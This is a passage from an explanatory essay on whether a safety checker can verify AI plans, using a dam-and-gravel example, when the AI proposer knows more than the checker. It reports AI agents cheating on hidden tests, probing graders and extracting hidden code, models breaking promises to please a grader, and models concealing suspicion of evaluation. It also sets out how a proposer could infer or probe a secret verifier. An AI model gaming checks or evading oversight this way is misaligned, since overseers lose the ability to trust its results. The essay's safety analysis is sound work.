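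Ammann's limit doesn't rule out such discoveries, because they are mathematical and involve no new physical principles. Restricting the training data doesn't rule them out either, since mathematics would be the same in the octopuses' universe. The table shows what a sufficiently capable proposer could find out under each kind of training, before it receives any observations in deployment.

| Possible discovery | Ordinary training data | Only the checking model | Only inputs equally likely under different physics |
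|---|---|---|---|
| A news report about gravel under the bridge | Yes | No | No |
| Gravel that the model's own equations imply | Yes, if it can see or guess the equations | Yes | No |
| A false mathematical assumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The modellers could make the last two discoveries themselves, since they would only need to reason about things they already have. They could also ask an AI system to look for contradictions and doubtful assumptions before any proposer trains on the model.

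## Moving the proposer's knowledge into the checking model

If the proposer knows about the gravel, the operator wants the checking model to include it before the next schedule arrives. Researchers are trying to extract such knowledge from AI systems, to have AI systems write the checking model, and to build a separate AI system that predicts but has no goals.

The proposer can contribute knowledge without proving it. If someone suggests that there is gravel under the bridge, a surveyor can go and look, so a false alarm does little harm. The greater danger is that nobody mentions a relevant fact.

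### Two reporters with the same training score

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It operates a building full of sensors and machinery, and people watch the diamond through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos they like.

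Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. Some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor could hardly have got that video right without taking the tampering into account, so the information must be somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report it. (More cameras might help too, but Christiano and colleagues don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.)

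An obvious approach is to attach a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The developers train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases. But two very different reporters would answer all the training questions correctly.

A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault or in the robber's bag. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. As long as people are right about the training cases, both reporters give the same answers on them.

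Suppose the dam's operator trains a reporter to predict whether a schedule will flood the town. The people who supply the training answers know how much water the tributary will carry, but they still believe the river overflows only above 20.

| Schedule | Highest real flow | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 15 | No flood | No flood |
| 8, 7, 15 | 16 | No flood | No flood |
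| 18, 6, 6 | 23 | Flood | Flood |
| 14, 8, 8 | 19 | Flood | No flood |

If the training uses only the first three schedules, both reporters get full marks. Adding 14, 8, 8 makes matters worse, because people would confidently label it safe and the training would penalise the honest answer. The trainers can't leave such questions out, since they don't know which of their beliefs are wrong. They could wait to see whether the town floods, but they wanted the reporter so they could find out beforehand.

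According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, training neural networks can build kinds of understanding that human-comprehensible scientific inquiry can't build with similar computing resources. A checking model that people have to understand has the same disadvantage.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to the idea of rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. If the camera shows the same picture whether the diamond is safe or stolen, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator can give different ones. Rewarding this sensitivity seems useful, but a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with some internal difference that has nothing to do with the diamond.

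*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun shone. A system that gives the answers its evaluators would accept can therefore do as well in training as an honest one.

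The theorem rules out certainty, so a method could still work most of the time. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internals.

Some researchers try to design training that distinguishes the two reporters. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), the language model that writes the training examples sees two sets of instructions, one of which introduces a bias, and can tell which set produced each answer. An outside reviewer would lack this information, so a system that only simulated a reviewer of the finished answers would do badly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under many levels of oversight, from weak to strong, so that people can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would want.

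Both methods depend on generalisation. Developers can plant a bias and check whether the system reports it, but they can't run the same test for the gravel because they don't know about it.

### Translating internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, look inside the system instead. An activation is a long list of numbers that represents a language model's internal state at one point in a text. One copy of the model receives an activation and describes it in words. A second copy sees only that description and tries to reconstruct the numbers, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the description can't be graded directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

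The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating Russian as the user's first language, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The tool also revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output.

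But the training doesn't require a description to be true, and many are partly invented. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports how often the claims in Anthropic's descriptions for Opus 4.6 fit the text the model was reading: 64% of the time for claims about themes, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for claims about details. A checking model needs details, so learning that the proposer is thinking about rivers and bridges would be little use if the description gave the wrong limit.

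The same post describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters started one translator on sensible descriptions and another on deliberately false ones, then trained both to reconstruct activations. The first explained 70% of the variation in the activations and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second translator's claims were implausible. One suspected reason is that both translators usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a decent reconstruction. The first translator's share of plausible claims also fell during this training, from 21% to 7.6%. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a description is true, at least in a model this small.

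A checking model that reads the proposer's activations is also limited to what the proposer is processing at that moment. If the proposer learned about the gravel from a newspaper article in its training data, that knowledge may not show up while it calculates electricity prices, so someone would have to ask it about the riverbed first.

Access to everything a system knows doesn't seem close. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar shift a year earlier, according to Nanda,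 Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The need for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey mentions that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

### Having AI write the checking model

An operator could also ask an AI system to write the checking model and have people review it. The system would draw on scientific knowledge, data and interviews with experts to produce a formal model with a list of assumptions. In ARIA's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann still wants people and AI systems to write models together, now moving between everyday language, diagrams and mathematics. The tools for doing this would also help experts put unspoken knowledge into words and show auditors hidden assumptions. As AI takes over more of the proving, she expects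 trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people would have to audit those most carefully.

ARIA had set aside £18 million to fine-tune machine-learning systems for its programme. It has moved that money into the modelling and verification tools because general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected. According to Ammann's programme page, broadening the tools so the next generation of AI can use them will achieve more than paying for specialised AI systems.

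The programme also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main field for its demonstrations, with £22 million for eight projects. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which the programme now considers false.

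Better tools could help modellers in any field, but they are easier to demonstrate in software than in a river valley. The thesis still lists uses beyond software, and the physical projects already under way will finish as planned.

In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark is more optimistic about how much of their knowledge AI systems could write down. He would use the most powerful neural networks to discover new knowledge and algorithms and turn these into ordinary software with a proof attached, without deploying the networks themselves. He notes that people can put a modest fraction of what they know into a program, whereas cats can't code. He conjectures that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting its knowledge.

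His evidence comes from tests in which a person writes a specification and an AI system writes both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. AI systems succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages used to write verified programs. On the easier task of proving that an existing program is correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures show rapid progress in meeting specifications that somebody else wrote, but they don't measure what fraction of its knowledge a system has exported.

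The knowledge gap could also grow even if the conjecture is true. Suppose a system knows 1,000 relevant facts and transfers half of them to the checking model, which leaves a gap of 500. If a later system knows 10,000 and transfers 90%, the gap is 1,000. The gap stays constant only if the share left behind halves each time the system's knowledge doubles.

Proving, at least, now takes much less work. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Verifying the seL4 kernel had taken 20 person-years.

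Modelling has probably not become easier to the same degree. An AI system can read a program's source code, which already describes the program in detail. For a river, it can write plausible equations in minutes, but somebody still has to find out what the riverbed looks like now. For one of ARIA's projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. The coding agents that modelled the ARC-AGI-3 games had an easier task, because they could test each draft against the real game immediately and at no risk.

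Checking the result is harder too. A proof checker rejects an AI system's proof if it contains a mistake, but no equivalent check catches the system leaving the gravel out of a model.

This matters most if the system that writes the model, or a copy of that system, later proposes plans. Suppose the system knows about the gravel but gives the limit as 20 and cites the last official survey. The citation is accurate, and an honest author that didn't know about the gravel would have written the same line, so the auditors can't tell concealment from ignorance.

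The auditors could test for concealment by giving the author documents that contain a known error and checking whether it reports the error. A system that often fails to report it would fail the test. But a system that recognises the test could report the planted error and still leave out the gravel. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' findings suggest that models sometimes suspect they are being tested without saying so.

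Having one AI system write the checking model and another propose the plans removes the writer's motive for leaving things out, provided that the two don't cooperate. But the system that writes the model must know as much as the proposer, or even a model written honestly will lack facts that the proposer can use.

### A predictor without goals

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and founder of the research organisation LawZero, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would know a great deal and have no motive to conceal any of it. It would form hypotheses about how the world works and use them to answer questions with probabilities, without trying to achieve anything. Its first use would be as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems. Predicting that an action will hurt somebody requires a good understanding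 of the world, but not goals.

Bengio proposes training Scientist AI to explain why people write what they do. Current language models learn to predict what people write, and people are sometimes mistaken or dishonest. If a job candidate tells an interviewer, "I agree with you," the training data would record that the candidate said this, which is true even if the candidate was lying. The system would then look for the best explanation, for example that the candidate wants the job. Bengio compares current training to training an actor, who imitates or pleases people, and his approach to training a psychologist, who tries to understand why people behave as they do.

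In the reservoir example, the data would record that a newspaper reported gravel under the bridge. The operator could ask how likely it is that the gravel is really there, and if the probability is high, the modellers could follow up with a survey.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said LawZero's system would assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language and could reuse most of the data and techniques behind today's models. He had also worked out mathematical conditions under which the system would be extremely unlikely to cause harm of its own accord.

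Whether such a predictor could match the best proposers depends partly on money. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier model would cost billions. Bengio thinks his approach might produce more capable systems. Wiblin was sceptical, because if Bengio were right, the leading companies would presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

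Equal ability wouldn't fully close the gap either. Suppose there are 100 false approvals, and the proposer and the predictor can each recognise 90 of them. If their blind spots are unrelated, the predictor misses about 9 of the 90 that the proposer recognises. If both systems learned from the same data in similar ways, their blind spots would overlap more and the predictor would miss fewer of those 90. Training the predictor on everything the proposer has seen would therefore help, even if it gives both systems some of the same misconceptions.

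The predictor also has to report what it has worked out. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. A predictor could learn to give high probabilities to statements that its evaluators would accept as true. Bengio proposes separating facts from people's statements to avoid this problem. This should help with lies and mistakes that the predictor can explain from other evidence. It seems less likely to help when everyone who prepares the data shares a false belief, such as the old limit of 20, and records it as fact.

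Keeping a predictor separate from an agent may be difficult too. A predictor that chooses which data to collect or which calculation to run first is already choosing actions. And anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent with a short program that uses the predictor to find the action that would best achieve a goal, then carries it out.

Bengio now plans to build an agent in roughly this way. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and he expects it to have the same kind of safety guarantees as the predictor. If the proposer and the checker used the same predictor, the proposer would have no extra knowledge of the river. But it would still search among plans, so it would be subject to the optimizer's curse, and a checker that relied on the same estimates would not detect this.

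### Why a closed gap can reopen

Suppose one of these methods works and the operator lowers the limit in the checking model from 20 to 17. Gravel keeps arriving, and the real limit falls by another 0.1 a week. If surveyors come every 13 weeks, the model's limit is about 1.3 too high by the next survey, and a proposer may infer the change from the river gauges before then. The operator could subtract 1.3 from the limit after each survey, which would cover steady build-up but not a landslide that fills half the channel overnight.

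When developers replace the proposer, the new one may know things that the old one didn't, and the tools for reading its knowledge have to change too. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method, both halves of the translator start as copies of the model they explain, so a new model needs a newly trained translator, and somebody has to test how often its output is made up. People must also review the changes to the checking model. In a thesis, Ammann calls for tools that help people follow research and development that moves orders of magnitude faster than they are used to.

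The operator can slow this down by keeping the same proposer for longer and clearing its memory after each schedule. The proposer would then start every task with the same background knowledge and learn only from that task's observations. Its schedules would probably get worse as its knowledge went out of date.

Another precaution is to give new gauge readings to the modellers first, and to the proposer only once the modellers have updated the checking model with them. This prevents the proposer from having newer data than the model, but the proposer may still infer more from the same data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator everything its laser scanner records. The operator can't interpret the resulting cloud of points, but the drone's AI system can use it to estimate the shape and distance of the objects around the drone.

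## Whether hiding the checking model from the proposer helps

If the operator can't keep the proposer from knowing about the gravel, the operator might still hide the checking model from it. The proposer would then know which releases flood the town, but not which of those pass the check.

The operator can try to hide the contents of the model, the verdicts on earlier plans, and any random choices the verifier makes during a check. Hiding one doesn't hide the others. For example, a proposer that has never read the model can still learn about it from a series of refusals.

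### Guessing what the model contains

A checking model built from published science is fairly easy to guess. *Davidad's bold plan for alignment* proposes that AI systems help people review about two million scientific papers and turn human knowledge into a formal model. A proposer trained on the same papers would have a good idea of what the model contains. It could also guess what the model leaves out, such as effects that textbooks treat as negligible or anything that has happened since the last official survey.

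The proposer could go further and build its own version of the checking model to practise on. Attackers have long done this with image classifiers. They look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a learned model misclassifies them. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and co-authors tested whether inputs that fool one model also fool others, and used this transfer between models to attack commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. According to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2017), they found that such inputs carry over between models with different parameters, training data and even machine-learning techniques. An attacker can therefore train a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target.

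Later results are more mixed. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a review, describes a large study of image classifiers in which it was easy to find inputs that made other models wrong in some way. Inputs designed to produce one particular wrong label rarely produced that label in another model. That limit does little to protect the dam's operator, because the verifier can only approve or reject, so any mistake about a harmful plan means approving it. Another review, *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), adds that inputs that fool one model don't always fool another, and that researchers don't fully understand why they sometimes do.

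One suggested explanation is that the weakness comes from the data rather than the particular model. Similarly, a proposer that builds its own river model from the last survey will copy the old limit, and will find schedules that pass in its model but would flood the town in reality. It may still get details wrong. If it assumes that the verifier allows for 5 from the tributary when it actually allows for 6, it will expect a release of 15 to pass, but the verifier will reject it.

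Some AI systems already reason about checks they can't see. One shortcut that *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists for coding agents is considering hidden tests and the grader's likely behaviour when they decide on a final version of their code. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that downloaded the original version of a test file from a public website, and the expected values then appeared in its solution.

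In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's belief about a grader can change what it does. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

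The researchers used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training apparently made the model's behavior depend more on what it had learned the grader rewards.

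A model like this will still seek the grader's approval if the developers hide the grader. It will act on its best guess about what the grader accepts, and if that guess is right, hiding the grader achieves nothing. But a wrong guess can protect the town. A proposer that believed the modellers had already corrected the limit to 17 would expect the verifier to refuse 14, 8, 8, and might not submit it. Guessing is also harder than reading the checking model's internal state directly, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent could.

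### What each verdict reveals

A proposer that guesses wrong about the model can correct its guess if it learns the verdicts. Suppose it knows about the gravel, wants to flood the town and doesn't know what limit the model uses. It submits a schedule that releases 18 on the first day, then schedules that release 17, 16 and 15, and the verifier refuses them all. Then it submits 14, 8, 8, which passes. After four refusals, it has found the most the model will allow on the first day. A proposer that only wanted revenue might do the same.

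*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar effort in Germany, where a campaign collected data from volunteers to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring agency.

The checker's verdicts are hard to hide from the proposer, because when an operator carries out a schedule, the proposer can tell that it passed. Even partial feedback can be enough for a proposer to fit its plan to the checker. In another case from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, an agent put an unexplained constant into its solution, and the output exactly matched a clue in the checker's feedback.

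Models may also probe for information deliberately. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of the task length, in human working time, at which it fails half the time depended heavily on how cheating was scored. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

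Suppose the operator does manage to hide the verdicts, for example by clearing the proposer's memory after each submission. The proposer can no longer learn from refusals, but it can still be lucky. If each submission has a probability p of passing the check and doing harm, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A blind proposer might have a p of 0.1%, while a hostile proposer with a signal like the satellite photographs, which pick out many of the model's errors, might have a p of about 8%.

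| Chance per try | Ten tries | A hundred tries | A thousand tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 8% | 57% | 99.98% | Practically 100% |

The blind proposer would need about 830 tries to reach the 57% that the informed proposer reaches in ten. The informed proposer does this without learning anything from the verdicts, so hiding them would not lower the 57%.

If the checking model is fixed, near-identical schedules don't count as separate tries. But an informed proposer can spread its tries over different suspected errors, such as the gravel, an old rainfall table and a faulty gate.

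Limiting the number of tries helps more. An operator who allowed one submission, and fell back on 10, 10, 10 after a refusal, would hold the risk to 8% per schedule, down from 57%, but 8% is still far too high for a town.

### Test data behind noisy answers

Statisticians have studied how many questions an analyst can ask about hidden data before the answers reveal too much. An analyst usually develops a hypothesis on one set of records and tests it on another, the holdout. This works well once, but if the analyst keeps adjusting the hypothesis after each result, it may end up fitting the quirks of the holdout rather than the world.

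Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst asks for an average, such as the share of days on which the river exceeds 17. Thresholdout calculates this average on both sets of records and compares the difference with a threshold plus random noise.

If the difference is below the threshold, Thresholdout returns the answer from the training records, which the analyst could have calculated anyway, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If the difference is larger, Thresholdout returns the holdout's answer with more noise added and deducts one from a budget. Thresholdout stops answering once the budget runs out.

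The noise makes it hard to tell whether any single record is in the holdout. With n records, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as there are fewer than roughly n² large differences. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this limit as quadratically many "bad" hypotheses.

The proven guarantee needs a lot of data. Suppose the analyst wants 1,000 answers that are all accurate to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, and the budget allows for a single large difference. This takes about 1.7 million records by the formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof. If the analyst had fixed all 1,000 questions in advance, about 530 records would be enough, by a standard calculation. The method may work with far fewer records in practice, but an operator who wants a guarantee can't count on that.

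Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument, which applies directly to verdicts. Suppose that, for any plan the proposer fixes in advance, the hidden data is misleading with probability at most β. After k yes-or-no verdicts there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and each history could lead the proposer to a different next plan. The chance that the data misleads the verifier about the next plan is therefore at most

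2ᵏ × β.

If β is one in a million, ten verdicts raise the bound to about 0.1%. After twenty, it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The bound grows much more slowly if nearly all the verdicts are the same. A hundred verdicts with at most two refusals have only 5,051 possible histories, which gives a bound of about 0.5%. An operator could enforce that limit on refusals by accepting no more plans after the second one.

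Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient method of this kind can answer more than about n² questions accurately against every possible analyst. The analyst in the proof knows the true distribution, uses the answers to reconstruct the hidden sample, and then asks a question about which that sample is misleading. A proposer could similarly find out which past days the operator tests plans against, then submit a plan that causes a flood only on other days.

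Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, objected that this gives the analyst a large advantage, because the analyst chooses the distribution. Someone who knew the distribution completely would have little need to ask questions about it. That is a fair point about scientists, but a hostile proposer that already knows the river would still have a reason to ask, because it wants to find out about the check.

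Nissim and colleagues then studied a version in which the analyst starts out knowing nothing about the distribution that the other side doesn't know. The limit of about n² questions still holds, although the proof requires stronger assumptions, of the kind that public-key encryption relies on. Closing the knowledge gap would therefore not let the operator safely answer an unlimited number of questions.

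These guarantees also assume that the data describe the world as it is now. If the hidden records predate the gravel, they are certain to mislead the verifier about the plan 14, 8, 8, so β is 1 for that plan even before the proposer asks any questions.

### Drawing the test after the plan is fixed

A random choice is easier to hide than a model because the verifier can make it after the proposer submits its plan, so the proposer has nothing to steal or guess beforehand.

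Suppose the verifier has 1,000 public rainfall scenarios. Once a plan arrives, the verifier makes 50 random draws from them and simulates the plan in each one. A plan that floods the town in 10% of the scenarios passes with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Knowing every scenario and the whole procedure doesn't help the proposer improve these odds. But if it knew the 50 draws in advance, it could write a plan that fails only in other scenarios and is certain to pass.

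Some designers of AI tests already use timing this way, though without the random draw. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, the software copies the grading criteria into the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished.

Random draws are good at catching frequent failures but often miss rare ones. A plan that causes a flood in one scenario out of 1,000 passes the same test 95% of the time. Retrying is also a problem. A plan that fails in 10% of the scenarios has a 0.5% chance of passing on each try, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in a hundred submissions.

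The operator could also choose the checking model at random. Suppose ten teams each build a model of the river, and the verifier picks one at random after the plan arrives. If nine teams have noticed the gravel and one hasn't, the schedule 14, 8, 8 passes 10% of the time. If all ten used the last survey, the schedule passes every time, so choosing at random doesn't help.

If the teams rely on AI systems, such overlap is likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same answer. More accurate models did this more often. One pair of models from different developers agreed on over 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

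Models from different companies also make similar errors in forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three such models predicted the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is about 53%.

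*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much a verifier's accuracy depends on the way it combines several models. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

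For a safety check, this suggests refusing a plan if any model objects, instead of picking a model at random or taking a vote. That would cause many more needless refusals. On the remaining 1.6% of questions, all 15 models were wrong, so no way of combining their answers could have helped. Checking plans about a river is very different from answering legal questions, so the share of mistakes common to all the models could be higher or lower. Sending one surveyor to the bridge would probably help more than adding ten models that rely on the old survey.

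### Experiments with hidden tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, directly measured what happens when experimenters hide a check from AI agents. They took programming tasks with automated tests and changed the tests to conflict with the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions if the two disagreed, so an agent could pass the tests only by cheating.

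When the agents could read and edit the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set. It sometimes rewrote the tests, and sometimes wrote code that detected a test and returned the result needed to pass it. When the experimenters hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks.

Letting agents read the tests but not change them was a compromise. Performance on the original tasks recovered, and agents could no longer pass by rewriting the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly that way. Agents could still write code to suit a particular test.

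Hiding the model would probably work less well for the dam than it did in ImpossibleBench, where a language model had planted the errors, for example by changing an expected result from 2 to 3. Knowing a lot about programming would hardly help an agent guess such a change. The old limit at the bridge is an honest mistake with an ordinary cause, so it would be much easier to guess.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the number of attempts agents could make. When agents could resubmit after a failure, the feedback helped them both fix real mistakes and find ways to cheat. Their average success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate in one set of altered tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

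Hiding tests lowers the success rate of newer models too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents handled a series of requests for changes to the same software. In one run, they could see the tests for earlier requests but not the new tests for the current one. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 succeeded 4 to 5 percentage points more often in this run than in a run that hid all the tests. The visible tests helped the agents avoid breaking existing features and revealed names and conventions that later requests assumed.

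Hidden tests can reveal failures that visible tests miss. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined them. Agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but Claude Code's average score on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 points lower. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs in place of a compiler.

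The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. More searching didn't reliably close them. An AI system's plan for a power grid or a supply chain would also have many interacting parts, so a check that examines the parts separately could have the same weakness.

These experiments don't make clear whether better models are safer in this respect. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models on SpecBench, but *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) reports that more capable agents exploited a visible score more often. Twelve of the 13 agents did so on at least one task, and 403 of 1,326 runs involved exploitation. The two results can both be right because the SpecBench gap also includes honest failures. Combining features is harder than writing them one by one, and stronger programmers fail less often. A more capable proposer may therefore make fewer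 honest mistakes and still be better at exploiting a check.

### What secrecy costs an honest proposer

Secrecy can also harm the party that keeps the secret. Ghalme and colleagues consider a bank deciding whether to lend to applicants who can spend money or effort to make their records look better.

Suppose the bank wants to lend to everyone with a true score of at least 50, and anyone can inflate their score by up to 10 points. The bank therefore sets the bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach it and nobody else can. If it keeps the bar secret, an applicant with a true score of 53 may believe that 58 is enough, inflate their score only that far, and be refused a loan the bank wanted to make.

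Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the bank's error rate the *price of opacity*. They estimated it using 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper. When applicants had only a few past decisions to learn from, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. When each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, secrecy still added about 4 points. Small misjudgements of the bar have large effects because applicants change their applications only as much as they think necessary, so many end up just short of it.

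Hiding the bar can also help. If a published bar is too low, unqualified applicants can game it, but some of them will fail if they have to guess where it is.

In this model, secrecy can only turn approvals into refusals, because an applicant who knows the bar can do anything that a guessing applicant can. The error rate counts wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals equally, but the dam's operator would accept many needless refusals to prevent one flood. Ghalme and colleagues' result is therefore a weaker argument against secrecy in a safety check than in a bank.

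The refusals still have a downside. A well-meaning proposer with a good forecast knows that the tributary will carry only 1 on the third day. If it doesn't know that the verifier always allows for 6, it may submit 8, 7, 15, which is harmless but doesn't pass, instead of 8, 8, 14, which is also harmless and would pass. If needless refusals become common, the operator may be tempted to allow more tries or loosen the check, and both would help a hostile proposer.

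An honest proposer also can't point out an error in a model it can't see. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and report a faulty test to a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with little loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The agents had access to the tests, so they could tell that something was wrong with them.

A proposer that has never seen the checking model can still mention the gravel. But it may know thousands of things about the valley, and it cannot tell which of them the modellers have missed. The operator could ask it what has changed since the last survey, which would reveal the gravel but not errors nobody has thought to ask about, such as a wrong unit in the spillway equation.

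### Who can inspect a secret model

Gabin Kolly, who wrote *Davidad's bold plan for alignment* with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, thinks the formal models don't need to be public and probably shouldn't be. He was answering a reader who worried that other groups could use the models to train more capable AI systems. Kolly acknowledged that secrecy would make international coordination harder, because it is difficult to invite many researchers to work on a model while protecting it from theft or publication. He thought an open model might be acceptable if training an AI system in it were too expensive for any other group.

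Kolly is concerned about rival developers, not the proposer. In the plan he describes, developers train the proposer inside the world model, which gives it far more contact with the model than any outsider has. Keeping the model from the public would make it harder to steal but would not stop the proposer from finding the model's errors.

Secrecy also conflicts with how the plan would make the model trustworthy. People would verify the model line by line, and a version-control system would record which stakeholders approved or rejected each part. The stakeholders might include governments, companies and religious groups. A leak seems likely with so many readers, and a later proposer could learn the leaked material during training. Limiting access to a few people would reduce that risk, but it would also make it less likely that any reader has the recent firsthand knowledge needed to spot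 an error, such as a mistake about the condition of a bridge.

By a rough estimate, if outside reviewers found and fixed 90 of every 100 false approvals and the informed proposer's signal stayed the same, the proposer's chance of success over ten tries would fall from 57% to about 9%. Publishing the checking model would probably improve the proposer's signal too, which would cancel some of that gain. It would cancel less if the proposer could already guess most of the model.

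The operator needs to keep the random draws secret only until the proposer has fixed its plan. The operator can then publish them with the model and the plan, so that anyone can repeat the check. Repeating it would not reveal the gravel, because every scenario uses the same limit at the bridge, but an engineer from the town who read the model might notice that the limit was out of date.

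## Guarantees that hold even if the proposer knows more

An engineer who reads the published model may notice the old limit at the bridge, but nobody can count on readers to find every error before the proposer does. A few kinds of guarantee hold even if the proposer finds an error first.

### Models that admit ignorance

Suppose a town has a flood barrier 2.5 metres high, and a plan would raise the river beside it. If the verifier uses a model that predicts a rise of exactly 2 metres, it approves the plan. If it uses a more cautious model that allows for any rise between 1 and 3 metres, it has to show that the plan is safe for every rise in that range. It rejects the plan, because a 3-metre rise would send water over the barrier.

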